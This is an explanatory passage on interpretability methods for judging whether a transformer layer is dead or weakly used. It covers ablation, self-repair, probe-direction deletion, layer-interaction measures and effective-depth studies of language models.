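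Their evidence is the shape of the response. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded reliably and roughly linearly to the dose, whereas a component that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights among other components could be quite different.

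In a two-layer model, self-repair can affect only some of the tests. If removing the whole second layer does no harm, self-repair can't be the reason, because there is no later layer to compensate. But the second MLP could compensate when only a₂ is removed, and the second layer could compensate when the first is removed.

Ablation can also change the scale applied by the final normalization. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that ablating a head reduced the norm of the residual stream on 91% of the tokens examined with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The change in scale alters the margins between answers, so it helps to hold the scale at its value in the intact model when measuring them.

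If a model keeps its accuracy without its first layer, the second layer might be compensating, or its ordinary output might already have been enough. The two cases can be distinguished by removing the first layer again while holding the second layer's output at the values saved from the intact model. If accuracy now falls, the second layer must have changed its output to compensate. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on their backup heads, and the right name's margin over the wrong one fell sharply.

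### Rare and longer inputs

An average over random test inputs can hide a layer that matters only occasionally. If the model needs its second layer for one input in 1,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of including no such input. At 95% confidence, 1,000 correct answers in a row rule out only error rates above about 0.3%.

Generating the rare inputs deliberately is more efficient. These include unbalanced strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets for a Dyck-1 recognizer, and long runs of consecutive integers for sorting. An induction test should vary the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated token.

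Each group needs scores for both the intact and ablated models. If the intact model succeeds and the ablated model fails, the layer is useful on those inputs. If both fail, the model's rule doesn't generalize to those inputs, and the layer doesn't correct it.

Removing part of a model simplifies it, and Friedman and colleagues showed that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it elsewhere. In the second layer of their bracket models, they projected the keys and queries onto four dimensions, chosen using a sample of 1,000 training strings. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training set. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

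Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in training. A simplified model can therefore make the original look better or worse at generalizing than it is. These experiments simplified attention rather than removing layers, but removing a layer carries the same risk.

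A layer's average output on lists of 16 numbers may be quite different from its average on lists of 256. If the researcher uses the short-list average for mean ablation on long lists, some of the damage may come from this mismatch. Computing a separate average for each length avoids the problem.

### More seeds and a one-layer control

One trained model can't show what training usually does. In the set of sorting models where 74% didn't need their second attention sublayer, three seeds would all have produced models that didn't need it 41% of the time. Ten seeds would have produced at least one model that did need it about 95% of the time. If 20 seeds produce no dead layers, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

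Results should be reported separately for each seed. In that same set of models, the average accuracy after ablation would be about 74%, even though nearly every model was close to either 100% or zero.

A useful control is to train a one-layer model with the same width, number of heads and MLP size. If this model learns the task, one layer is enough and training can find a one-layer solution. But a two-layer model may still depend on both layers, as in the image-labeling experiment by Singh and colleagues.

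If the one-layer model fails, it is worth trying several seeds and learning rates before concluding that the task needs two layers. Giving the one-layer model the heads from both layers tests whether the heads have to work in sequence, while keeping the original number of heads per layer tests whether one of the existing layers would be enough.

A test for a dead layer must keep the weights fixed. If the model recovers when it is retrained after a layer is removed, the remaining layer can learn the task alone, but it may not have been doing so before the removal. A one-layer control has the same limitation.

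### Why deleting a probe's direction is not enough

Jiang showed that deleting the direction a linear probe uses to find information doesn't test whether the model needs that information, because the information is usually still there afterwards. Deleting the probe's direction for the answer from the first layer's output and checking whether accuracy falls is therefore a poor substitute for removing a layer.

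Suppose a model stores the same number y in two places, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the model uses the first copy, accuracy collapses even though y is still available, but if it uses the second, accuracy stays the same even though the model depends on y.

Trained models behaved similarly. In the first layer of a four-layer transformer that tracked bracket depth, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In models that tracked whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, deleting one direction had almost no effect, although later tests showed that most of these models depended on the information.

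Jiang's better test repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction, ideally until no linear probe can beat guessing. It then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In the transformer that tracked depth, deleting 32 probe directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random directions removed only 4%. Deleting 100 of the 128 dimensions was less informative, because deleting 100 random directions already removed 59%.

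Even after 100 deletions, a new probe identified the depth correctly 31% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The method also applies only to information that a linear probe can detect. Jiang's result weakens the evidence from Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching models, where deleting a depth direction did no harm, because the models may have used depth information that remained elsewhere.

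### How much the first layer changes the second

Another way to study two layers is to measure whether the second responds to what the first wrote. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define this interaction exactly. Let h be the residual stream entering the first layer, g₁ the update that the first layer adds (its attention and MLP outputs together), and g₂ the second layer's update. The interaction is

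δ = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

The interaction is the second layer's normal update minus its update when the first layer is missing. Suppose the input h is 1, the first layer adds 2, and the second layer adds half of whatever it receives. The second layer's update is normally 1.5 and is 0.5 without the first layer, so the interaction is 1. Kim and Lim also divide the size of the interaction by the size of the normal update, which gives 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

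An interaction of zero doesn't mean that the second layer is dead. In the name task `John Mary Mary`, the first layer could add John + Mary to the stream at the final position, and the second could subtract the repeated Mary, reading it directly from the embedding. The second layer would make the same update with or without the first, but John and Mary would be tied without that update.

A large interaction shows that the layers depend on each other, but it doesn't show that the second layer is useful. The second layer's output may depend heavily on the first and still lie in directions that the readout ignores. Ablation measures whether the answer depends on a layer.

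Kim and Lim warn that weak interaction with a neighboring layer doesn't make a layer safe to remove. When they removed the pair of neighboring layers with the weakest interaction from the language model Pythia-1B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the pair with the strongest interaction raised it only to 90.6. In most of the other models, removal tended to do less damage when the interaction was weaker.

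### Weakly used layers in language models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had relatively little effect on the layers after it, but layers in the second half were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token.

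A layer can interact weakly with other layers without being dead. The later layers seem to make mostly independent improvements to the prediction. They matter much less for predictions at later positions, so they probably aren't producing intermediate results for the model to reuse. The main experiments used only ten math problems and took the largest effect across them, but similar patterns appeared in other Llama and Qwen models.

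Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems used more layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but the share of layers in effective use stayed about the same. Training models to write out long chains of reasoning didn't increase that share.

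Training can change how a model uses its depth, though. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a relational reasoning task. With few constraints on training, the models used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems. When training was also designed to preserve their general language ability, they started combining information in earlier layers but didn't reach answers earlier on easier problems.

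Kim and Lim also found that layers become more dependent on one another during pretraining. In Pythia-6.9B, the average interaction between neighboring layers rose from 0.30 to 0.54 of the later layer's update. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak dependence in the second half of Llama, because the average covers the whole model, and in the smaller Pythia-410M, the strongest interactions among groups of three or more layers were in the earlier part.

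A weak effect in a language model may have a different cause from an unused sublayer in a sorting model. In sorting, the first layer probably leaves almost no error to train the second. A language model always has some error left because ordinary text is never fully predictable, so its later layers continue to receive some gradient.

A layer can seem dead when many layers share the work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a regime in which each layer makes a small adjustment along a smooth path. Removing any one of these layers would do little damage, but removing many could do a lot. A dead layer contributes nothing, so removing progressively larger groups of layers would help to distinguish the two cases.

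Growth in the residual stream may also contribute. At the start of training, normalization gives the sublayers outputs of similar size, but the norm of the stream they add to grows with depth, so later updates change it proportionally less. Larger weights could compensate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages them.

In some models, attention may have stopped distinguishing between positions. In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found many deep layers in GPT-2 models where every position attended in nearly the same way, which they call "lazy layers". When they used the last four layers of a 12-layer model to initialize a new four-layer model, it trained no better than one with random starting weights, but earlier layers gave a better start.

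That result doesn't show that the lazy layers were useless in their original models. A layer that refines an almost finished prediction could be valuable at the end of a model but a poor starting point for a new one. Uniform attention doesn't make a layer dead either, since the bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained with perfectly even attention still needed that attention. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that collapsed attention leaves almost no gradient for the query and key weights. If so, the lazy layers could stay weak even while the model still has plenty of error to reduce.
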